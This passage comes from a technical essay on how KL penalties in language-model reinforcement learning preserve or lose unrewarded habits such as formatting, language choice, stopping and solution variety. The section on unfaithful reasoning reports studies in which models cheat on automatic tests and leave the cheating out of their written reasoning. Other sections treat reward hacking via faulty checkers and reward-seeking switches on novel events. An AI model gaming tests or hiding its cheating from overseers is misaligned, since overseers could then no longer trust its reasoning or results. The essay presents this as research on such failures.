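Tidiness falls by 23 points overall only because the model now gives far more correct answers, which were always less tidy than wrong ones. Within each group, it formats answers exactly as it did before. The fall still matters to users, who receive fewer tidy responses, but a developer who measured only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability to format its work.

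The same thing can happen with the variety of a model's responses, which researchers often measure by entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that a policy's entropy is approximately the average of the entropies of its correct and wrong responses, weighted by how common each is. In their experiments, the wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of the correct ones. Entropy can therefore fall as accuracy rises, even if the correct responses stay just as varied.

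Language is a more serious case. The earlier model begins 10% of its responses in Chinese, and its accuracy is 60% in Chinese and 50% in English, so Chinese makes up 11.8% of its correct responses. Under the penalty, the best policy can't use Chinese more often than that for any β above zero, whereas the reward alone sets no such limit.

The limit may give no protection on a harder question. Suppose a user asks in Korean, and the reference model answers in English 1% of the time and is correct only when it does. A policy that imitates its correct responses would therefore always answer in English. The best policy would use English 36% of the time with β at 0.25 and 99.6% of the time with β at 0.1. This fits the earlier finding that harder training problems made a model more likely to abandon Korean, although other mechanisms could also produce that result.

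### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The best policy, π*, is also exactly the distribution you get by filtering responses drawn from the reference model. The filter keeps every correct response and keeps each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β), which is 1.8% when β is 0.25. In the worked example, 30% of the draws are correct and 1.3% are wrong but kept, so 96% of the kept responses are correct.

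The filter depends only on the answer, so it cannot favour tidy responses over untidy ones with the same answer. But if correct responses are already less tidy than incorrect ones, the filter will leave a less tidy collection.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives this idea a formal basis. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results to get posterior probabilities. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) plays the role of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Step 2 of the derivation shows that maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from this posterior.

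Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation alone treats a language model only as a way to choose the best response, when developers also want it to remain a good model of text. In their view, the penalty turns the task into updating what the model already knew. They acknowledge that this gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't show that the reference model's behaviour is worth keeping. For example, a developer who wants every response to be tidy has no reason to accept the reference model's rate of 90%.

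### What each departure costs

A policy's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm in the KL divergence is a sum:

ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = Σ ln [π(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)].

Averaging over responses that the policy writes gives the chain rule. The divergence of a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each position:

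KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ KL(π(· | earlier tokens) ‖ π_ref(· | earlier tokens)) ].

The KL penalty sums over every token in the response, including the explanation, the line breaks, the stop token and any text after the boxed answer, regardless of which part the grader extracts.

The chain rule also gives the best policy's probability for each token. Let V be the chance that the reference model will reach a correct answer from a given point. The best policy's probability for each possible next token is the reference probability times 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) · V, with V taken after that token, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.25, the multiplier before rescaling is almost twice as large for a token that leads to success 60% of the time as for one that leads to success 30% of the time. Two tokens that leave the same chance of success, such as two ways of laying out the same equation,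 keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

If the grader scores the first boxed answer, nothing after that box affects V, so the best policy continues or stops exactly as the reference model would. If the grader scores the last box instead, stopping can affect the reward. Suppose the reference model stops 90% of the time after boxing a correct answer, and half of its continuations end with a wrong box. With β at 0.25, the best policy stops about 95% of the time, because stopping now raises the expected reward.

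Since β is the reward given up per nat and a correct answer earns 1, the penalty on a departure equals the gain in accuracy needed to offset it. For instance, a departure penalised by 0.58 is worth making only if it raises accuracy by more than 58 percentage points.

If the reference model uses a format 90% of the time and the trained model abandons it, the trained model always writes what the reference model writes 10% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The table compares this with other departures, at the β from the worked example and at the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

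| Departure from the reference model | Nats | Price at β = 0.25 | Price at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy half the time instead of 90% | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.0005 |
| Never tidy instead of 90% | 2.3 | 0.58 | 0.0023 |
| Starting in English 99% of the time instead of 1% | 4.5 | 1.13 | 0.0045 |
| Always missing a stop that the reference makes with probability 0.999 | 6.9 | 1.73 | 0.0069 |
| Garbled text that diverges by 1 nat at each of 100 positions | 100 | 25 | 0.1 |

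At β = 0.25, no possible gain in accuracy would offset the penalty for the switch to English, because the reward cannot rise by more than 1. At β = 0.001, a gain of half a percentage point would offset it, but the garbled text would still require a gain of 10 percentage points.

So a weak penalty does much more to discourage text that is odd throughout than to discourage a single decision with large consequences. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes the general point that if a policy departs from the reference by at least some fixed amount at a constant share of positions, the penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the response.

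Over-generation is closer to a single decision. If the reference model stops at a given position 99.9% of the time, a policy that always continues there adds 6.9 nats of divergence. If the policy then continues just as the reference model would, every later position has zero divergence, so the total is the same for 5,000 extra tokens as for five. The total grows only if the text reaches another position where the reference model would normally stop and the policy continues again. The divergence is smaller when the reference model stops less reliably. If it stops only half the time, always continuing adds just ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

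### Why rewarding variety is not enough

One might expect an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, to prevent the same damage, since a policy that has collapsed onto one garbled text has very low entropy. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus of weight η and no KL penalty, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/η),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The reference model does not appear in this formula. All responses with the same reward are equally likely, so a garbled correct solution is as likely as a tidy one.

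Meaningless text then dominates because there is so much more of it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, and hardly any of them are readable. This is consistent with the samples from Ziegler and colleagues, whose entropy bonus produced more varied gibberish.

Adding an entropy bonus with weight η to a KL penalty with weight β weakens the protection. Under the best policy, a text's probability is then proportional to its reference probability raised to the power β/(β + η), multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If β and η are equal, that power is a half, so a tidy text that was nine times as likely as an untidy one with the same answer becomes only three times as likely.

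### A lopsided reference stays lopsided

The preservation result applies to bad habits as well as good ones. If the reference model is tidy in only 10% of its correct responses, the best policy is also tidy in 10% of its own correct responses, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a defect, because they want models to produce a variety of good answers. In one of their simulations, the reference policy made one group of answers 15 times as likely as another with the same reward, and training left that ratio unchanged. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more comforting conclusion from the same formula. It notes that the best policy gives every response some probability if the reference does, so it cannot collapse onto a single one. But that probability may be one in a million, and users would never notice the difference between that and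 a collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. They tried KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.03 with several random seeds, and in all but one run the model came to give only one of the two numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the original model already preferred.

This result only partly supports their explanation. The best policy would have kept the original proportions, so a model that began with a moderate preference for 1 should have kept that preference. Runs that settled on 2 moved against it. Self-reinforcement and random drift fit these collapses better than the objective does.

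Their remedy changes the rewards of good responses so as to cancel the reference model's preferences among them. The reward for a good response y becomes

r(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)],

where z is a good response that the reference model considers likely. Less likely responses get a larger bonus, and the best policy gives all good responses the same probability. In the number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

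This remedy is risky for unrewarded behaviours. If "good" means only that the boxed answer is correct, the remedy makes tidy and garbled solutions equally likely, much as an entropy bonus does. GX-Chen and colleagues reported no such damage when they applied it to creative writing and conversation, and scores from a separate reward model improved. But the training reward came from a model that evaluated the entire reply, so incoherent text would presumably have scored badly.

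A developer can improve on the reference model's habits more directly by rewarding the behaviour, as DeepSeek did for language, or by fixing the habit with supervised training first and using the improved model as the reference.

### What happens when training misses the best policy

All of these results describe the policy that maximises the objective, and actual training may not reach it. The proportions in π* are the same for every positive β, but the push towards them is not. Let q be the current rate of some habit, and let z and z_ref be its log-odds in the policy and the reference model. If the reward is indifferent to the habit and a single parameter controls it, the penalty pushes z towards z_ref with strength

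β · q(1 − q) · |z − z_ref|.

The push is weak when β is small. It also weakens as the habit becomes very rare, because q is then close to zero. This is also when the habit most needs restoring.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated this problem with 300 possible responses. Two groups of responses were correct, and training used samples of 8, 16 or 32 responses and a β of 0.01 or 0.05. In 92.4% of 900 runs, one of the correct groups became so rare within 1,000 steps that a sample would contain fewer than one of its responses on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 steps. The simulation gives each response its own adjustable score, so it leaves out anything a real network learns about one response from another, but it shows that sampling noise can overwhelm a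 weak penalty even when the best policy would have kept both groups.

Shared parameters cause another difficulty. Return to the model that is more accurate in Chinese, and suppose that training can change only how often it uses each language, not its accuracy in either. Setting the pull of the reward equal to the push of the penalty gives

z − z_ref = (0.6 − 0.5) / β.

With β at 0.25, the share of Chinese rises from 10% to 14%. With β at 0.001, the log-odds rise by 100 and the model almost always uses Chinese. A fully flexible policy would stay below 12% in both cases, because it could favour correct responses within each language. Real networks lie between these extremes, so β matters much more in practice than the formula for π* implies.

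Dymetman gives a small example of the same problem. The task is to write three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so that the last matches the first. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no record of the first token when it writes the third. The ideal policy would give about half its probability to correct sequences with a different token in the middle, such as 0, 1, 0. With β at 0.2, the trained model instead wrote the same token three times in 97% of cases. With β at 0.1, it wrote 0, 0, 0 in 97% of cases.

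Large language models are far more flexible than this model, but Dymetman found that training also collapsed at low β when the model took both earlier tokens as input and could represent the ideal policy.

Experiments with language models suggest that a strong penalty can protect unrewarded behaviours, though how much it reduces performance varies by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with β between 0.001 and 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, the model's solutions scored 0.91 for diversity before training and 0.93 after training with β at 0.3. The trained model solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. Another method, which trains the model again on correct solutions found earlier, scored 0.56 for diversity and solved 79.7%. On the MathIR task, the model trained with β at 0.3 solved only 20.7% of problems, compared with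 81.6% for the other method.

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by penalising only changes in how the model writes correct responses. For each correct response in a group, their method takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It then subtracts the group's average log ratio for correct responses and penalises the remainder. In the worked example, every correct response becomes about 3.2 times as likely, so the remainder is zero and the rise in accuracy is not penalised.

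They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with competition mathematics. A conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved the variety of correct responses about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.3, and it consistently reached higher accuracy. But the method does not restrict wrong responses, so a model could still write garbled text or switch language whenever it failed to find the answer.

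## How much protection does the penalty guarantee?

The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's habits for each answer. A trained model that only stays within a given total divergence from the reference model may lose those habits, because the total doesn't determine which behaviours have changed. A divergence of 4.6 nats, less than some well-known training runs allowed, is enough for a fault in 1% of the reference model's responses to appear in all of the trained model's responses.

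### How far a fault can spread

Suppose that a fault, such as running on after the answer, has probability p under the reference model and q under the policy. Sorting the responses into those with the fault and those without it splits the KL divergence, just as grouping them by answer did earlier:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = kl(q ‖ p) + q · [divergence among faulty responses] + (1 − q) · [divergence among the rest],

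where

kl(q ‖ p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The last two terms of the first equation are never negative, so kl(q ‖ p) cannot exceed the total divergence. If a run stays within a KL budget, the fault can spread only until kl(q ‖ p) equals that budget.

| Rate under the reference model | Highest rate with 0.1 nats | Highest rate with 1 nat | Budget that allows the fault every time |
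|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 69% | 2.3 nats |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 4.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 22% | 6.9 nats |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 13.8 nats |

The last column is ln(1/p). A policy reaches these limits by multiplying the probability of every faulty response by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. The bound also holds for averages over a fixed set of prompts, but an average can hide a large change on a few of them. A mean KL of 0.1 nats could come from 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest.

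Ziegler and colleagues allowed their models 6 or 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference model, depending on the task. Six nats is enough for a fault to spread to every response if it appears in about one in 400 of the reference model's responses, and 10 nats is enough if it appears in about one in 22,000. So neither budget alone could have prevented a fault that started in 1% of responses from spreading to all of them.

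A budget of that size does limit faults that the reference model almost never produces. For example, if the reference model's chance of writing garbled text were e⁻¹⁰⁰, a budget of 10 nats would limit garbled text to at most about 10% of responses.

These limits are worst cases, in which all the allowed divergence goes into one fault. There is no particular reason to expect that when the fault doesn't raise the reward. For example, one simple way to raise a score is to sample n responses and keep the best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence of this method, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses. That is enough to make a layout fault found in 1% of responses appear in all of them. But if the score is unrelated to layout, the fault still appears in only 1% of the selected responses.

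### From the penalty weight to a budget

Developers often set β rather than a budget. A policy that does at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective must satisfy

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (rise in expected reward) / β,

since otherwise the penalty would outweigh the gain. A reward of 0 or 1 cannot average more than 1, so the divergence is at most (1 − starting accuracy)/β. Moya and colleagues prove that training which starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient never exceeds this limit.

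In the earlier worked example, the reference model was right 30% of the time and β was 0.25. The limit is 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 nats, so a fault that starts at 1% could rise to at most 73%. The best policy in that example diverges by only 1 nat, and it leaves the fault at 1% if the fault is unrelated to the answer. With β at 0.001, the limit is 700 nats, which excludes almost nothing.

A policy can also come close to the best objective without resembling the best policy. Its objective falls below the maximum by β · KL(π ‖ π*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity, which follows from the earlier derivation of π*. Suppose the best policy is untidy 10% of the time, and training ends with an objective 0.005 below the maximum. With β at 0.25, the trained policy is at most 0.02 nats from the best one, so it is untidy at most about 16% of the time.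 With β at 0.001, it can be 5 nats away and untidy every time.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 against the sentiment classifier and compared its reward with the best possible reward at each level of divergence, which they estimated by reweighting samples from the original model. After 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the trained policies' rewards were still well below the best possible. Longer training closed most of the gap.

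### Why simple faults need few nats

The bound depends on how often the reference model makes a given mistake, and a model that predicts human text may make it more often than people would. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is especially likely for simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

A policy can stay close to a model trained to imitate a good teacher without staying close to the teacher. Suppose the teacher never ignores a pupil, but the model does so once in a thousand conversations. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the teacher, because the policy sometimes does something the teacher never does.

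Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L). The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted person acts. Another hypothesis makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to pursuing a high reward.
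2. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
3. Past behaviour cannot separate the two, because the event has not yet happened. When it does happen, the predictor still gives the switch a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) or more.
4. A policy that makes the switch therefore diverges from the predictor by at most about Δ · ln 2 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

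A switch that takes 10 bits to describe would need at most about 7 nats of KL divergence. Those bits must describe the event, the reward and how close to the maximum the policy must get. More examples of the person's behaviour hardly help, because they rule out only events that have now occurred, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

No real language model is such a predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without instruction training. One copy played a student. The policy, based on another copy, played a teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary penalty was difficult to tune because it either became negligible once the policy found a high-reward strategy or prevented any learning. They instead built a network that could not exceed a total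 KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing in reply. The sentiment classifier treated the student's silence as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns. After several silent turns, the reference model also predicted silence, so staying silent added little further divergence. With 10 nats, the policy moved towards the same behaviour with less success. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policies and 85% with the 10-nat ones.

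The researchers then lengthened the conversations without increasing the budget. This lowered the divergence per token, but silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A low average per token is therefore little reassurance, since a 10,000-token reasoning response at 0.001 nats per token still diverges by 10 nats in total.

The result is good evidence that simple faults need little divergence. It fits the earlier calculation for over-generation, where missing one stop token could add thousands of tokens with no further divergence. It is much weaker evidence that RLVR would push a model toward such faults, because the experiment rewarded silence, whereas a final-answer reward does not reward the faults themselves.

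Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference rather than replacing KL divergence with another measure. They show that a limit on total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability instead of comparing ratios, would be worse even with a perfect reference. Their new reference would give each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted person gives it, and would ask for help with the probability left over. If the true model is among them, a policy within a given divergence of this reference is also within that divergence of the person. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a reference for a large language model.

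### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

The penalty can also fail because of how errors in the reward are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true value plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can gain a very high measured reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true value.

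Suppose the reference model produces a response with an error of at least t with probability 1/t². A policy that produces such responses with probability 10/t gains about 10 in expected reward. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats at t = 1,000, and only 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the reference model's probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats at either value, because responses with very large errors would be much rarer.

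Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, so it doesn't arise when rewards are 0 or 1. No response can earn more than 1, and raising the expected reward by 0.1 requires moving at least 10% of the probability from rejected responses to accepted ones. But the two-outcome bound still applies. If a faulty checker accepts certain wrong answers, and the reference model gives them 1% of the time, a policy can give only those answers with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

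The theorem matters more for developers who add a learned score for style or helpfulness. Kwa and colleagues examined two learned reward models, and most of their tests pointed to light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of divergence for a reward gain of about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the corresponding guarantee for light tails assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

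### When the penalty acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues measured what a penalty added in RLHF. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. The score from the large model, which served as the true score, rose at first and later fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. It roughly followed

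d · (a − b · ln d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a and b depended on the smaller reward model. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

Changing the penalty weight β did not change a policy's true score at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so a developer could have got the same true score by stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment. With the penalty, the smaller model's score was higher at each divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. This is not very surprising, because the best policy under the penalty is by definition the one that the smaller model scores highest for its divergence.

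Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and they have less confidence in it than in their other findings. It also provides little evidence about layout or how responses end, because two policies could have the same overall score while one had better endings and the other better explanations. But stopping training early is a real alternative to a penalty, and the two-outcome bound covers both because it depends only on the divergence a policy has reached.

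### A penalty that also preserves faults

Suppose two developers train the same model with the same grader and KL penalty, but one wants the reasoning in Korean and the other in English. Their runs are identical, so training isn't guaranteed to suit both. The penalty doesn't help, because it depends on the policy and the reference model, which are the same in both runs.

Moya and colleagues apply this argument to correct and incorrect answers that a faulty checker accepts alike. They prove that no adjustment based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses. A KL penalty limits the size of a change regardless of its direction, so keeping an error rare requires both a small divergence and a reference model that seldom makes the error. Moya and colleagues audit some accepted responses for correctness, which provides information the training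 record lacks. In their experiments, a correction based on these audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

The penalty can even undo an improvement. Suppose half of the reference model's outputs are tidy, and training happens to raise the policy's share to 90%. If the reward ignores tidiness, only the penalty affects it, and the penalty pushes the share back towards 50%.

Over-generation shows how much the choice of reference model matters. Suppose a base model stops only 1% of the time after its answer. If the grader scores the first answer, the best policy still stops no more than 1% of the time. If the grader scores the last answer and continuing always loses the point, the best policy stops 36% of the time with β at 0.25 and 99.6% with β at 0.1, as in the earlier example of the Korean question. Penalizing distance from a base model that runs on therefore helps preserve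 that habit, and a larger β preserves more of it.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty preserves variety and helps performance on new problems if the base model is capable, but can hinder learning if the base model is weak. In its analysis, the penalty also lowers accuracy on the training problems.

A reference model can also cause trouble by being too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines policies that choose numerical actions and start from an expert's examples. Far from those examples, the reference may wrongly become almost certain of one action, and the divergence of a policy that chooses any other action then grows towards infinity. In the experiments, this made learning slow and unstable. The equivalent for a language model would be a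 reference that gives a useful token a probability of one in a billion. Choosing that token every time would add 20.7 nats to the divergence.

### Losing ways to solve a problem

A common behaviour can disappear with much less divergence than a rare one needs to become common. If the reference model uses some method in 10% of its solutions, a policy that never uses it needs to diverge by only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. Even a method that the reference uses half the time can disappear with a divergence of only 0.69 nats. With β at 0.001, the penalty for losing that method is 0.0007, which is less than the reward from a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

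If the two models in the KL divergence are swapped, the penalty becomes large when the policy abandons something the reference model often does, because KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over what the reference model writes. Reducing the method's use from 10% to one in a million gives about 1.06 nats in this direction, ten times as much as in the usual one, and the figure grows without limit as the method disappears. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the usual penalty left models with a single style of solution, while the reversed one produced several. With the usual penalty or none, models also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

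Such losses are common in RLVR. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on five kinds of problem that have several correct solutions. It measured variety as the chance that two correct responses use different solutions:

1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c. Variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. Afterwards, in the worst case, it did so for only 22. As described earlier, a strong penalty prevented such losses on one task but reduced accuracy severely on another.

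*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) gives a reason why a fixed penalty may not preserve a less successful strategy. A strategy here is a group of responses that training tends to strengthen or weaken together. In the paper's simplified model, each strategy has a fixed average reward, and the best policy multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward. If one strategy is right 80% of the time and another 70%, β = 0.25 multiplies the odds by 1.5, while β = 0.001 multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰. The earlier preservation result is consistent with this because it compares responses with equal rewards.

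In experiments on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, five training methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty, improved accuracy at first and then collapsed abruptly. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored 43.3% both with and without the penalty. A method that prompted the model with four different approaches to each problem, and stopped any one of them from growing much faster than the rest, reached 56.7%. The prompts alone brought little or no improvement. A penalty can therefore fail to prevent a collapse, although a larger β might have done better. The explanation that accuracy collapsed because strategies disappeared is less certain, because it rests on a theory with several simplifying assumptions.

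### Reasoning that omits what the model did

A KL penalty applies to a model's written reasoning as well as its answer, and this may make the reasoning less faithful. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two sizes of the open model Olmo, with β at 0 and at 0.02, on programming problems whose automatic tests allowed cheating. With the penalty, the models more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem properly and then cheated, even though their instructions said the reasoning must match the output. The smaller model cheated about equally often in both runs.

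The chain rule suggests a possible explanation. The reference model often writes honest attempts at a problem, so similar reasoning adds little divergence. A short cheat at the end changes only a few tokens, but openly planning it could change many more, so a policy could get the same reward with a smaller penalty by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have established the effect, because they had only these two comparisons and did not repeat them with more random seeds. Yudelson and Ivanov cite the finding in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, but their own runs had no KL penalty and so could not test it. Those runs do suggest that removing the penalty is not enough to make a model reason openly about cheating. GPT-OSS 120B often wrote that it was about to cheat, but Kimi K2.5 cheated without ever saying so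 explicitly. Near the end of its training, GPT-OSS also began to produce random tokens in a small fraction of its responses, and Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run.

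## What happens on prompts that training never uses?

If a model is trained only on mathematics, the KL penalty does not penalise changes in how it writes letters. By the chain rule, the penalty covers every token of every sampled response, but the model samples responses only to the training prompts. Two policies that answer mathematics questions identically therefore have the same penalised objective, even if one writes letters in gibberish.

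Training on mathematics can still change how the model writes letters, because the same parameters produce both the solutions and the letters. Suppose the reference model uses numbered steps in 99% of its solutions and 10% of its letters, and one parameter affects how often it uses them in both. Suppose also that training happens to raise the log-odds of numbered steps by 2.

| Prompts | Numbered steps before | Numbered steps after | Divergence |
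|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99% | 99.9% | 0.006 nats |
| Letters | 10% | 45% | 0.41 nats |

Only the first row counts toward the penalty. With β at 0.1, the model loses 0.0006 of reward, and nearly half the letters it writes are now formatted as numbered steps.

### Why on-policy training may stay close anyway

On-policy training can reinforce only what the model already writes, which tends to keep the model near its starting point even without a penalty. As shown earlier, the closest always-correct policy is the reference model restricted to its correct responses. If the reference model was right 30% of the time, that policy diverges from it by −ln 0.3, or about 1.2 nats. Supervised training on someone else's solutions has no similar tendency to stay close. If only 1% of the model's own correct responses are in the style of those solutions, imitating them adds at least another 4.6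 nats.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. They treat training as two alternating steps: discard the wrong responses, then fit the model to the rest. The proof needs a nearly exact fit each time and a set of possible policies with a geometry that neural networks generally lack. Training with small gradient steps can also end at a different policy. In the earlier softmax example, untidy responses rose from 75% to 89% of the correct ones, whereas the closest policy would have kept them at 75%. That shift adds only about 0.06 nats to the KL divergence from the starting model, so it is safer to say that training ends at a close policy than at the closest one.

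### Does divergence on one task predict losses on others?

To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either supervised training or GRPO without a KL penalty, and varied the training settings. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and IF-Eval. As the models improved at their new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised training, most sharply after training on mathematics.

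The researchers looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a much smaller network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained the network to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was a correct answer to a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. A curve based on the divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models.

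This divergence was KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the usual penalty uses KL(π ‖ π_ref). The two can differ a good deal. If a policy raises accuracy from 30% to 99.9% and changes nothing else, the divergence is 1.2 nats in the penalty's direction and 4.2 nats in the other. In the small network, though, the penalty's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the parameters had moved predicted it much less well, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58.

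Reinforcement learning may have caused less forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses, or because it also pushes down wrong ones. To separate these explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the science questions. One trained only on the model's own correct responses, and the other trained on both right and wrong responses from other models. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like supervised training, so training on the model's own responses appears to explain the difference.

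If a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others, a penalty on mathematics prompts would indirectly protect letter writing by limiting the overall change to the model. But Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why divergence would cause this damage, and they did not test the largest models.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Chen, Razin and colleagues, gives evidence against a simple rule. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IF-Eval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the CountDown number puzzle, and measured the average drop in performance on the tasks each model had not been trained on. They also tested two of the models on AlpacaEval, which compares conversational replies with GPT-4's. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval before training. The supervised examples for this model came from a larger Llama model.

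| Training | Gain on trained task (points) | Average loss on other tasks (points) | AlpacaEval afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 23.5 |
| IF-Eval, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 43.1 |
| MMLU, supervised | 11.1 | 38.5 | 11.6 |
| MMLU, GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 | 41.2 |
| CountDown, supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 | 0.0 |
| CountDown, GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 | 42.0 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the question about letters. After supervised training on an arithmetic puzzle, the model's replies never beat GPT-4's, but after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle they were as good as before.

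These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β at 0.05. Removing it made little difference to gains or losses, except for Llama models trained on IF-Eval. So in most of these cases, something other than the penalty protected the other tasks.

Across the two smaller models, divergence and forgetting correlated at only 0.52. Qwen2.5-1.5B diverged by 34.9 in its GRPO run on CountDown and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. When it trained on MMLU with correct responses it had written before training began, it diverged by only 3.0 but lost 14 points. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss within each task, but the same divergence evidently does more damage on some tasks than on others.

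The second of those runs fits the theory poorly in another way. A model's own correct responses are samples from the closest always-correct policy, so imitating them should be safe. It wasn't, probably because the researchers drew only five responses per prompt and went through the data twice, so the model could learn those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. Drawing new responses at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting.

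Chen and colleagues also simulated training with simple bell-shaped distributions, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. On-policy training left the old distribution largely intact when the new task was close to something the model already did, but began to damage it as the new task moved further away. This agrees with Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. Good results on familiar tasks may therefore not carry over to training that teaches a model something very different.

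### When the rules or the language change

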